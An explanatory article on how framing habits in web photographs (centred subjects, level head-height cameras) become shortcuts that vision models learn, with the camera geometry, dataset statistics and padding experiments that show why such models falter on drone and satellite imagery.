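# Composition shortcuts learned from web photographs, and why they fail on aerial views

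## What is a composition shortcut, and what does a drone see differently?

A composition shortcut is a rule that a computer vision model learns from how people frame photographs, and that fails when the framing changes. Vision models learn from very large collections of photographs, most of them taken by people who held the camera roughly level at about head height and pointed it at their subject. A drone's camera flies far above head height and usually points down. Models that do well on ordinary photographs often do worse on aerial pictures, and framing habits are one suspected reason among several.

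Suppose a woman stands on a pavement and a man ten metres away photographs her. She appears upright in the middle of the picture and takes up slightly less than a fifth of its height, with sky at the top and paving at the bottom. People farther down the street look smaller and their feet are higher in the frame, but their heads are roughly level with hers.

Now suppose a drone with the same lens hovers 40 m up and 40 m back from her and points its camera at her. The sky is gone, and the heads no longer line up in a row. She is still in the middle of the picture, but she fills about a fortieth of its height, and the other pedestrians are scattered above and below her. If the drone hovers directly over her with its camera pointing straight down, only her hair and shoulders are visible, and their orientation in the picture depends on which way the drone faces.

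The drone images in *Seeing Across Skies and Streets* (2026), a paper on rebuilding scenes in 3D from ground, drone and satellite pictures, come from ordinary drone heights of 30 to 120 m. *FlyPose* (2026), which deals with detecting people's posture from the air, reports that the camera's angle tends to hide the face or the legs and distorts the body's proportions. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) adds that a person may be visible only from above, at any rotation.

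### Habits, shortcuts and shifts

Photographer's bias refers to the regularities in a set of images that come from how people frame and take pictures. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, illustrate it with the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where nearly every picture is a close-up with the dog's face in the centre. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, give the fullest description. People put objects at the centre of the frame and take pictures standing upright, with the sky at the top and the sofa on the floor, so an object's position in the frame becomes a clue to what it is.

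Capture bias is an older name for much the same thing. The survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014) explains it as the effect of image composition on a dataset. The most common form is centre bias, a term people use both for the tendency of subjects to lie near the middle of images and for the tendency of a model to do better on what lies there. A dataset can have the first tendency without every model trained on it having the second.

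Composing photographs this way is fine, but it causes problems when a model learns the composition as if it were a property of dogs or streets.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, the stars in the training images always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always appear at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two perfectly: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. All three would fit any number of additional images of the same kind, so ruling out the location rule requires images with the shapes in other positions. A person would have meant the shape rule, but nothing in the training images indicates that.

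*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning more formally. It splits a model's input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and shortcut learning means relying on the spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but during use it no longer does. In a composition shortcut, the spurious feature comes from framing, such as the row of the image in which an object stands.

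A composition shortcut is different from distribution shift, which is any difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as p_train ≠ p_test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night, a shift that need not involve how people frame photographs. Going from street photographs to drone photographs is a distribution shift that changes people's position, their size in pixels, the side of them that the camera catches, and the background. A model that fails on drone images has met a distribution shift, but the failure alone doesn't show whether it also relied on a composition shortcut.

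### When is a regularity useful?

A model that ignored where things usually are would be throwing away good evidence. So which regularities deserve the name of shortcut?

Steinmann and colleagues argue in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Their running example is a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to judge the bird by its body, but a relevant one if the task is to judge it by habitat. They also distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks spending time on water, from those introduced by data collection, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature.

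Framing habits mostly come from how images are collected, not from nature. Dogs, for example, appear at the centre of photographs because photographers put them there. "The sky is up" has both sources, since gravity keeps the ground below the sky, but a picture shows it that way only if the camera is upright.

A good example of a useful regularity predates modern networks. In *Putting Objects in Perspective*, Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2008) built a system that estimates how large a pedestrian or a car should look at each place in a street photograph, given the height of the camera. They did not know the camera height for any particular photograph, so they started from a guess based on other photographs. Its most likely value was 1.67 m, which they note is eye level for a typical adult man. The system then revised the guess using the objects it found in the picture.

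This approach uses photographer's bias explicitly, keeping camera height in the calculation as a variable that can take other values. A network trained only on pictures taken from about 1.67 m can get the same answers by treating that height as fixed, and testing it on those pictures would not reveal the difference. The geometry shows the errors this causes when the camera is at another height.

### The camera and the horizon line

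Five things describe the camera well enough for present purposes. Camera height is its height above the ground. Pitch is its tilt up or down, with 0 degrees for a level camera and -90 degrees for one that points straight down. Roll is its rotation about its own viewing axis, the thing that makes a seascape slope. The field of view is the angle of the scene that it takes in, here always measured from the top of the picture to the bottom. The focal length, measured in pixels, expresses the same fact as the field of view in a form that suits the formulas. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Single View Metrology in the Wild*, convert one to the other with

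f = (image height / 2) / tan(field of view / 2).

A picture 1,000 pixels high with a field of view of 50 degrees therefore has f = 500 / tan 25°, or about 1,072 pixels. All the numbers below use this camera.

The horizon line is where very distant points at the camera's own height would appear in the image. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) describes it, in the language of drawing, as the viewer's eye level. *Horizon Lines in the Wild* (Workman, Zhai and Jacobs, 2016) distinguishes it from the skyline, which is where sky and ground meet in the picture and which hills or houses can push up. The direction of gravity and the pose of the camera determine the horizon line, even if a wall blocks the whole view. Anyone who knows the camera's internal calibration can therefore work out its pitch and roll from the horizon line.

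Now take a level camera over flat ground. An object stands at distance Z, measured along the viewing axis, and its ground contact point (the place in the image where it meets the ground) appears y pixels below the horizon line. The camera is at height Y, so the contact point is Y metres below the viewing axis and Z metres ahead. The light ray from that point to the camera makes one triangle outside the camera and a smaller one of the same shape inside it, which gives y / f = Y / Z, or

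y = fY / Z.

Objects farther away have a smaller y, so their bases are closer to the horizon, which is why distant things on the ground appear higher in a picture. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) rearrange the formula to get the distance, Z = fY / y, and state that this assumes flat ground and a camera whose height and tilt are fixed or known. The formula doesn't require knowing what the object is, so it gives the same distance for a fridge and a cow whose lowest edges are on the same row.

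The same pair of triangles works for the object itself. If its true height is H and it appears h pixels tall, then h = fH / Z. Dividing this by y = fY / Z removes both the focal length and the distance:

H = Y × h / y.

An object's height H is the camera's height Y times h/y, where h is the object's height in the picture and y is the distance in the picture from its base to the horizon. Hoiem and colleagues rely on this relation, which also explains why the heads in the street line up. If a person is exactly as tall as the camera is high, H = Y, so h = y, and the top of the head is on the horizon at every distance. The head of a slightly taller person is just above the horizon, and that of a slightly shorter person is just below it. A child of 1.1 m, photographed from a height of 1.67 m, reaches about two thirds of the way from her feet to the horizon, whether she stands near or far.

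By the same arithmetic, when the camera is 40 m up, a person 1.70 m tall (the average that Zhu and colleagues assume) covers only 1.70 / 40, or about 4 percent, of the distance in the image from their feet to the horizon. Everyone on the street appears below the horizon, and far below it unless they are very distant. The top of a 40 m tower block now touches the horizon line.

| Level camera at | Distance of the person | Feet below the horizon (pixels) | Person's height (pixels) | Top of the head |
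|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 m | 5 m | 358 | 365 | 6 pixels above the horizon |
| 1.67 m | 10 m | 179 | 182 | 3 above |
| 1.67 m | 40 m | 45 | 46 | 1 above |
| 40 m | 100 m | 429 | 18 | 411 below |
| 40 m | 200 m | 214 | 9 | 205 below |
| 40 m | 400 m | 107 | 5 | 103 below |

The distances for the drone start at 100 m because a level camera 40 m above the ground captures no ground nearer than 86 m, given that the bottom edge of the picture is 500 pixels below the horizon. From head height, the visible ground begins at 3.6 m.

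Both formulas hold for the drone just as they hold for the man on the pavement. What fails is any rule with a particular Y inside it, such as "feet 179 pixels below the horizon means ten metres away", or "people's heads are on the horizon". The relation itself is a useful regularity, and the same relation with the camera height frozen at that of a standing photographer is a composition shortcut. (What the frozen height does to an estimate of distance gets a worked example in a later section.)

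### Pointing the camera down

Drone pilots seldom keep the camera level. *Depth-Aware Image and Video Orientation Estimation* (2026) describes how the horizon line moves up in the picture as the camera pitches down. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues put it f × tan(pitch angle) pixels from the centre. With a field of view of 50 degrees, that is 189 pixels at 10 degrees down, 390 at 20, and 500, the top edge of the picture, at 25. At any steeper pitch the horizon is out of the picture, because the top row points only 25 degrees above the middle row and so shows the ground.

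An oblique view is an aerial view with a pitch between level and straight down. The pitch is often steep. *AerialMetric* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of drone images for testing distance estimates, shows the same scenes at pitches of -45, -60, -75 and -90 degrees, from heights of 80 and 120 m, using two cameras with horizontal fields of view of 63 and 83 degrees. Judging by the shape of its sensor, the wider camera has a vertical field of view of about 61 degrees. Even at -45 degrees, the top edge of its frame is about 15 degrees below level, so the horizon is out of frame in every image. Song and colleagues observe that existing datasets for this task consist largely of horizon-level views.

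In an oblique view, ground higher in the frame is still farther away. When the 50-degree camera is 40 m above flat ground and pitched 45 degrees down, the bottom row shows ground 15 m ahead of the drone and the top row shows ground 110 m ahead. But ground now fills the whole picture, including the upper half, where a level camera would show none, and a given row corresponds to a different distance than in the street photograph.

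The tilt also makes the formula for object height inaccurate, because the formula is exact only for a level camera. Hoiem and colleagues expected it to work well in ordinary photographs, because people tilt their cameras only slightly and pedestrians' heads lie near the horizon. The conditions they listed under which it may do badly include objects that don't rest on the ground and a very large tilt, as in an overhead view. From the drone 40 m up and 40 m back, at a pitch of -45 degrees, the woman in the street appears 23 pixels tall, with her feet at the centre of the picture and the horizon line 1,072 pixels above them, outside the frame. Even with the correct camera height, H = Y × h / y gives her height as 0.87 m, about half the true value. Zhu and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the pitch in the full expression, but the pitch then has to be estimated, and with the horizon out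 of frame, the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere in the picture.

Van Dijk and de Croon point out that when the camera rolls, the horizon slopes, and the distance to an object on the ground depends on its horizontal as well as its vertical position in the picture.

A nadir view is an aerial view straight down, at a pitch of -90 degrees. Over flat ground, every point of the ground is then at the same distance along the viewing axis, namely the height of the drone. The top row, the bottom row and the centre all show ground 40 m away. Position in the frame carries no information about distance in this sense. (Measured in a straight line from the lens, ground at the middle of the top or bottom edge is 44 m away, but this depends only on how far a point lies from the centre, and up and down make no difference to it.)

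When a drone looks straight down, people's heads also don't always point towards the top of the picture. A person standing 10 m to one side of the point beneath the drone has their feet 268 pixels from the centre of the picture and the top of their head 280 pixels from it, because the head is nearer to the camera. Upright things therefore appear to lean outwards, so heads point towards the top of the picture near its top edge and towards the bottom near its bottom edge. If the drone turns on the spot, the whole pattern of streets and people rotates in the picture.

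The formal definition of a shortcut fits the nadir view well, because the image row carried information about distance in training and carries none in use. It fits the oblique view less well, because the row is still informative and only its meaning has changed. The broader definition, a rule that works on the training images and fails where the habits do not hold, covers both. The difference between the views matters because a model could in principle relearn what the rows mean at a pitch of -45 degrees, but at -90 degrees over flat ground the rows carry no information about distance for it to learn.

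### Satellite images are another matter

Satellite pictures also look down, but satellite cameras work differently from drone cameras. *Leveraging Vision Reconstruction Pipelines for Satellite Imagery* (Zhang, Sun and Snavely, 2019) describes cameras hundreds or thousands of kilometres from the scene, with a sensor that records the image row by row as the satellite moves along its orbit. At that distance, the variation in depth within a scene is tiny compared with the average depth, so perspective almost disappears.

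When a drone flies 40 m above a street, the roof of a 20 m building is half as far from the camera as the street is, so a metre of roof spans twice as many pixels as a metre of street. From a satellite 500 km up, a metre of roof spans only 0.004 percent more pixels than a metre of street. Because this difference is so small, *Single View Geocentric Pose in the Wild* (2021) treats a small piece of a satellite image as a parallel projection, in which parallel lines in the scene stay parallel in the picture. Tall buildings lean in satellite images taken at an angle, but within such a piece they all lean in the same direction, whereas under a drone that looks straight down they lean away from the centre of the image.

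## How alike are the photographs that models learn from?

Researchers have checked how far photographs fit the generalisation that the subject is centred and the camera is level and at head height. They measure the subject's position using the boxes that annotators draw around objects, and estimate the camera's angle from the geometry of the picture. Camera height is much harder to recover, and there is little evidence about it.

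### Where the subject sits

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured subject position in ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Every picture in its validation set has boxes around the objects of the labelled class. To calculate an object's centre score, they took its horizontal distance from the middle of the picture as a fraction of the width and its vertical distance as a fraction of the height, then subtracted the larger fraction from 1. A class's score is the average over its objects. An object in the exact middle scores 1, and one that lies a tenth of the width to the side and a fifth of the height down scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, for a tiny object on the edge of the picture, and tiny objects scattered at random would average about 0.67. A separate size score gives the share of the picture that the object's box covers.

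In most classes, the objects were highly centred, and the average box covered about half of the picture. On a map of all the box centres, most points are near the middle, some lie along the horizontal and vertical lines through it, and very few are in the corners. The map's logarithmic scale makes rare positions look more common than they are. The class "toyshop" had the highest score for both centring and size, "volleyball" had the lowest centre score, and "balance beam" had the smallest objects.

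The two scores aren't independent. If a box has the same shape as the picture and covers half its area, its sides are 0.71 times as long as the picture's. The box fits in the frame only if its centre is within about 0.15 of the picture's width or height from the middle, so its centre score is at least 0.85. Some of the centring in ImageNet can therefore be explained just by photographers getting close. The woman in the drone picture filled only a fortieth of its height, so she could have been almost anywhere in it.

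ImageNet's boxes seem good enough for this purpose. Fatima and colleagues compared them with the output of an automatic detector and found an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, although 139 classes scored below 0.8. They also describe a method that needs no boxes, in which Taesiri and colleagues enlarged pictures, cut crops from different positions and ran a classifier on each crop. The central crop gave the highest accuracy, even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two test sets meant to differ from ImageNet. The classifier processed each crop as a separate picture, so this result is evidence about where the subjects were.

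COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, usually with several annotated objects in each picture. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (Szabó and Horváth, 2023) uses it as the main example of centre bias. The paper's heatmaps show that both the centres of the objects and the full areas of their boxes concentrate in the middle of the picture and seldom reach the edges. The paper gives no numbers with the heatmaps, so we can't tell from them whether COCO is more or less centred than ImageNet. Part of the pattern would appear even if photographers placed objects at random, because a large box that fits inside the frame has to cover the middle.

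### Tilt, roll and the horizon line

Workman and colleagues recovered camera angles by structure from motion, which matches many photographs of one place to work out where each camera stood and which way it pointed. They started from 185 such reconstructions, mostly of tourist landmarks, built from photographs people had posted on sharing sites such as Flickr. This gave them 100,553 pictures with a known horizon line. The two older horizon benchmarks had 103 and 102 pictures, and all the pictures in the smaller one came from a single camera with no roll.

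A reconstruction comes out at an arbitrary angle, so it doesn't show which way is up. The common remedy is to average the up directions of all the cameras, which assumes that upward and downward tilts cancel out. This works in many places but fails where everyone photographs one landmark from the same side, as at Notre-Dame in Paris, presumably because they all tilt their cameras up. Workman and colleagues assumed only that the average roll is zero. The cameras' left and right directions should then lie close to one horizontal plane, which they fitted to the data.

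So they assumed the zero average but found the spread around it. They described roll with a Student's t-distribution with 2.43 degrees of freedom, which has a narrow peak and fat tails. Under that curve, about 7.5 percent of photographs are more than three times its scale parameter away from level, compared with 0.3 percent for a bell curve. Most people hold the camera nearly level, but some pictures are strongly rolled. For tilt they used a smoothed histogram instead of a formula, and they showed the horizon positions as a density plot.

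In *Puffin-World*, Liao, Luo and colleagues (2026) give figures in degrees for far more pictures. Their model, also called Puffin-World, can estimate roll, pitch and vertical field of view from a single picture, among other things. They used it to annotate 28 public datasets containing about 44.5 million pictures in total. A selection of the figures follows, where negative pitch means the camera points down.

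| Dataset | Pictures | Roll: standard deviation | Pitch: mean | Pitch: median | Pitch: standard deviation | Field of view: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.33 million | 7.8 | -7.8 | -3.7 | 15.7 | 25.6 |
| COCO | 122,000 | 6.2 | -7.3 | -4.0 | 15.0 | 32.5 |
| Open Images (labelled photographs) | 8.32 million | 6.2 | -3.1 | -1.1 | 14.8 | 31.2 |
| CC12M (web pictures with captions) | 10.9 million | 5.7 | -2.8 | -0.3 | 11.8 | 29.0 |
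| Megalith-10M (Flickr photographs) | 9.38 million | 6.7 | -3.1 | -2.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SA-1B (pictures for outlining objects) | 898,000 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 34.4 |
| AP-10K (animals) | 10,000 | 8.1 | -9.2 | -6.1 | 13.9 | 23.2 |
| EgoObjects (objects seen by the wearer of a camera) | 242,000 | 8.0 | -24.5 | -25.6 | 15.3 | 36.7 |
| DeepFashion (studio photographs) | 13,700 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 32.1 |
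| TartanAir (computer-generated scenes) | 307,000 | 15.1 | -5.3 | -4.4 | 23.8 | 71.4 |

In all 28 datasets, the median roll is within 0.3 degrees of zero. Pitch varies more. In the first five datasets of the table, its mean is lower than its median, which suggests a tail of pictures taken with the camera pointed well down.

The formulas from the previous section convert these angles into a horizon position. A picture with COCO's median pitch and median field of view has its horizon 12 percent of the picture's height above the middle. The figure is 14 percent for ImageNet and only 1 percent for CC12M.

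But the medians don't show how widely camera pitch varies. At ImageNet's median field of view, the horizon leaves the frame once the camera pitches down by more than 12.8 degrees. The mean pitch is -7.8 degrees, and one standard deviation below it is -23.5 degrees. A fair number of ImageNet pictures therefore probably have no horizon, and "eye-level view" describes the dataset only loosely. Drone pictures are still much steeper. The shallowest pitch in the drone images of Song and colleagues, -45 degrees, is 2.4 standard deviations below ImageNet's mean and 3.6 below CC12M's.

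On four benchmarks with known cameras, Puffin-World's median error was about 0.3 degrees for roll, 0.5 to 1.0 for pitch and 1.6 to 2.7 for field of view. A smaller version for mass annotation may have larger errors. Liao and colleagues trained Puffin-World on views cut from panoramas, with pitch and roll spread evenly between -45 and 45 degrees. A model trained on ordinary photographs might default to level on ambiguous images, but Puffin-World's training did not favor level views, so the crowding around zero is more believable.

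But those training views included no pitch steeper than -45 degrees, so there is little reason to trust its estimate for a nadir view, and the table can't be used to count such views.

Sets of video and 3D scans often cover an even narrower range of camera angles. According to Liao and colleagues, roll in these sets typically stays within 5 degrees of level and pitch within 10, because people carry the camera by hand and mostly move it without turning it much. RealEstate10K, a set of video clips of homes, fits this pattern, with standard deviations of 1.8 degrees for roll and 7.9 for pitch. TartanAir, whose camera was not handheld, clearly does not.

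### How high was the camera?

No large collection of photographs recorded camera height in 2020, so Zhu and colleagues estimated it using people and cars as size references. The relation H = Y × h / y also gives an object's height Y if the camera height H is known: Y = H × y / h.

Their system first estimates the pitch and the field of view, which together fix the horizon line, and finds the people and cars. A second network receives only the coordinates of their boxes and the distances from the boxes to the horizon. It estimates a camera height, projects the objects back into the frame at that height, compares the result with the boxes, and corrects the height over several rounds. The system withholds the picture from this network because appearance can mislead. In one pair of photographs, two groups of standing people take up about the same space in the frame, although one camera was much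 higher than the other.

Camera heights estimated from people and cars in a photograph are only approximate, because people and cars vary in height. Zhu and colleagues assume a mean height of 1.70 m for people, with a standard deviation of 0.09 m, and 1.59 m for cars, with a standard deviation of 0.21 m. For a level camera at 1.67 m, an error of one standard deviation in the object's height shifts the estimated camera height by about 9 cm if the only object in view is a person, and 22 cm if it is a car. That is accurate enough to tell a standing photographer from a kneeling one, and having several people in view should reduce the error.

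For the people-only version, Zhu and colleagues kept COCO photographs in which the people are likely to be standing on a surface, with both head and ankles visible. This left 10,547 photographs for training and 2,648 for validation, about 11 percent of COCO. The resulting camera heights describe only photographs of whole standing people. The filter removes close-ups and would also remove most views from straight above. The 1.67 m figure from Hoiem and colleagues is similarly limited because it describes street scenes.

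*Puffin-World* classifies camera height more coarsely. Liao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input), sort their panoramas into five levels: underwater, low (under 1 m), eye level (about 1.5 to 2 m), high (about 3 to 10 m) and aerial (above 20 m). They instructed it to assume a horizontal camera and judge height by where objects lie relative to the horizon line, the same geometry as in the example of the heads in the street. A drone at 15 m fits none of the levels. They labeled height only for the panoramas used to build their own training set. For the 28 public datasets, they estimated roll, pitch and field of view, but not height.

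### Where the habits come from

Only the fovea, a small area of the retina, sees fine detail, so people turn to put whatever interests them in the middle of their view. Szabó and Horváth suggest that this is why people also centre subjects in pictures. They add that people find centred pictures more pleasing, and Fatima and colleagues also attribute the bias to taste. Neither paper tests these explanations.

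Much of the variation in pitch comes from what people photograph and where their bodies are when they do it. Suppose a photographer holds the camera 1.6 m above the ground and centers the frame on a dog 4 m away. If the middle of the dog is 0.3 m above the ground, the camera has to point 18 degrees down. The median pitch in AP-10K is only -6.1 degrees, so many of the photographers presumably crouched or stood farther back, or the animals were taller than dogs or higher up. EgoObjects has the steepest mean in the table because the people wearing its cameras looked down at their hands and at nearby things. Photographs of shop shelves in SKU110K, another of the 28 datasets, average -13.9 degrees. At Notre-Dame the subject is far above the camera, so photographers tilt the camera up.

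Selection is a third source of similarity. People upload the photographs that came out well, and dataset builders then choose among those. Workman and colleagues noted that their collection of landmark photographs had few if any forests, crop fields, industrial parks or residential streets, so they added 500,000 views cut from Google Street View panoramas. These views had more varied scenery, but the team drew their camera angles from the distributions it had measured in the tourists' photographs.

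Some of the regularity may arise when people take pictures, and some when they choose among them. Measuring how much comes from each would require photographs taken in random directions, at arbitrary and mostly dull places, with no regard for the rules of photography. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), who describe this requirement in *Dissecting Image Crops*, knew of no such dataset.

### Web and social-media collections

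Most of these figures describe pictures from Flickr or search engines, but many large models learn from other sources and from far more pictures. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model without labels on a very large collection of automatically selected web images, mixed with a small amount of ImageNet-1k. The forerunners they list include two models that learned from Instagram pictures, one by Mahajan and colleagues (2018) that used data attached to the pictures and one by Goyal and colleagues (2021) that used no labels. They also mention two recent models trained on more than 40 billion pairs of images and text, about 900 times the number of pictures in the 28 datasets of Liao and colleagues combined.

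Statistics on framing in social-media collections are rarely published, and the framing may differ from Flickr's. Flickr attracts people who care about photography, while Instagram has many arm's-length self-portraits and pictures of food taken from directly above. The food pictures are nadir views of a sort, taken from half a metre up. They could accustom a model to overhead views without teaching it anything about streets seen from 40 m.

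The measurements above don't count aerial images, but the pitch figures give a loose upper limit on the share of steep views. In a set with CC12M's mean and standard deviation, at most about 7 percent of pictures can have an estimated pitch of -45 degrees or steeper. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. The true share is probably much smaller, and it would include the plates of food but miss drone pictures with a shallow pitch.

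Even when aerial views are a small share of a collection, a model can still be trained on many of them. If 1 percent of CC12M were aerial, that would be 109,000 images, far more than the 13,195 that Zhu and colleagues used.

### Can a network tell when the framing is off?

Van Hoorick and Vondrick trained a network to tell which photographs had been cropped. They collected about 700,000 uncropped photographs from Flickr and cropped half of them at random. Each crop had the same proportions as the original, touched one of its edges and kept between 50 and 90 percent of its length and width.

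They compared three versions of the network. The first received only a thumbnail of the whole picture, 224 by 149 pixels, which shows the composition but not fine detail. The second received only 16 small patches at full sharpness. Patches carry traces of the lens, such as coloured fringes, which arise because glass bends different colours by different amounts. These fringes vary with the patch's distance from the centre of the lens. The third version received both the thumbnail and the patches. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

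| Test photographs | Thumbnail | Patches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 79% | 77% | 86% |
| Flickr, without people | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| Camera upright | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| Upright, with many vanishing lines | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Camera tilted | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| Close-up texture | 54% | 67% | 66% |
| Blank, smooth surfaces | 51% | 55% | 50% |

Sixteen people judged 100 of the Flickr photographs and were right 67 percent of the time. The thumbnail network did better using only composition, apart from any darkening of the corners by the lens that was still visible in a thumbnail. Van Hoorick and Vondrick have in mind clues such as half a face at the edge of the frame.

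The lower five rows of the table come from photographs that they took themselves, with two models of phone. From upright to tilted pictures, the thumbnail network lost 14 points and the patch network lost 6. If the phones' lenses had caused the trouble with tilted pictures, the patch network should have lost at least as many points as the thumbnail network. Tilted photographs look unusual even when nobody has cropped them. The thumbnail network depends on composition, so its larger loss is what one would expect if it had learned how photographs normally look and used departures from that as evidence of a crop.

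These test sets are small, with 15 to 127 pictures each. An accuracy of 58 percent has a standard error of about 4 points on 127 pictures and about 13 points on 15, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The task also directly rewarded the two networks for learning framing. A network that learns to name dogs gets no such direct reward, and it can use the dog's position only if its design preserves that information.

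## How can a network learn where things usually sit in the frame?

Until about 2020, many researchers believed that the convolutional networks that dominated computer vision in the 2010s couldn't use an object's position. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often a 3 by 3 grid of learned numbers, over the picture. At each stop, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which the next layer processes in the same way. The filter stays the same at every stop, so a dog on the left and the same dog on the right produce the same responses in different places. Many networks then reduce each feature map to its average or maximum, which should remove the information about where the responses occurred.

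Azulay and Weiss trace the idea that convolutional networks ignore position to Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s inspired these networks and who wrote that shifting a pattern doesn't affect the final response at all. Some early networks, such as AlexNet, ended in layers with a separate weight for every location, so they could learn positions. The idea was about networks without such layers, but it is wrong for them too, because they can use the edges of a picture to learn where things are.

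### How the border gives position away

At the edge of a picture, part of the filter extends past the border, where there are no pixels. The usual fix is zero padding, which surrounds the picture with zeros so that the feature map is the same size as the picture.

A filter five pixels wide, with a 1 at one end and 0s elsewhere, can shift a single row of pixels two places to the right. A bright pixel at the left end of the row moves to the third place, but one at the right end vanishes because the layer computes no outputs past the end of the row. The maximum of the feature map is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which lets the network distinguish left from right.

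Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed the same effect in two dimensions. They placed an identical patch at the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a single-layer network to classify the patch's location. The network had one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and a final max-pooling step. It was always right, whereas a network that could not detect position would have been right half the time.

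They also counted how many outputs each pixel contributes to. With a filter five pixels wide, a pixel in the interior of a row contributes to five outputs. With zero padding, the outermost pixel contributes to only three and its neighbour to four. Without padding, the counts from the edge inwards are one, two, three, four and then five. Pixels near the border therefore have less influence on the result, and a network can learn filters that exploit the difference.

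In a single layer this affects only the outermost few pixels. But each value in the second layer depends on several values in the first, so the border's influence spreads inwards with every layer. A value's receptive field is the area of the input that can affect it, and in modern convolutional networks this area is typically several times as large as the picture.

To measure how far inwards the border's influence reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet pictures to 56 by 56 pixels, pasted each into one of two corners of a black square, and added black borders of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still tell the two corners apart with a border of 128 pixels, which is farther than any point in a standard 224-by-224 input lies from an edge (at most 112 pixels). BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. Filters trained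 on ImageNet and then frozen carried position information farther inwards than random filters did, although nobody had trained them to report position.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether these networks, which can use position, will do so when the task doesn't call for it. They used small black images, each containing a red block and a green block, and the task was to say whether red was to the left of green. In the training images, the red-left pairs were always near the top and the green-left pairs near the bottom, so a network could learn either the order of the colours or the height in the frame. One test set kept this arrangement, and another swapped top and bottom.

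| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Circular padding fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge. Full convolution adds enough zeros that every pixel contributes to the same number of outputs.

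The two test sets differ only in where the blocks are, so the drop in accuracy in the first two rows shows that the network learned a position rule. An accuracy of 0.2 percent is far below guessing, which means that the network almost always answered by height and ignored the colours. This is a small-scale composition shortcut, like the stars and moons example of Geirhos and colleagues, but in convolutional networks, which many researchers had thought could not detect position. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and position predicted the answer perfectly, which it never does in photographs.

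### Reading position out of trained networks

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether two networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet pictures also encode position. They froze each network's weights and attached a small readout layer to its feature maps. They then trained the readout to produce the same target for every picture, such as a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The readout can do this only if the features contain information about where each point is in the picture.

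The scores below are rank correlations between the output and the target, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

| Readout attached to | Left-right map, photographs | Top-bottom map, photographs | Left-right map, plain black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The black image has no content that could reveal position, so the position information must come from the network. The readout had no padding of its own and recovered no position information from the black image directly.

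From the pixels of photographs alone, the readout recovered a little about top and bottom (the 0.13 in the first row) but almost nothing about left and right. This may be because the pictures have the sky at the top, although Islam and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Position was easier to read from the deeper layers of VGG16. The correlation for the left-right map rose from 0.10 in the first of its five blocks to 0.66 in the last. Part of the rise may come from the larger number of feature maps in deeper blocks, but position was also easier to read from the last block than from the fourth, which has the same number. When Islam and colleagues removed all padding from VGG16, the correlation using all the blocks fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This supports the idea that padding is a main source of position information, but the network had learned its filters with padding, so removing it may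 also have damaged the features in other ways.

A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), avoids that problem by training a new network for each type of padding. The left-right correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding and 0.20 with none. At first sight, these results contradict the experiment with the coloured blocks, where the network without padding relied on position the most and circular padding prevented the network from relying on position at all.

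The two experiments test different things, however. The coloured blocks show whether the network's single final answer depends on where things are. It can easily do so without padding, because pixels near the edge contribute to fewer outputs. The readout tests whether each point of the feature map carries its own coordinates. Without padding, there is no rim of zeros to locate the points by.

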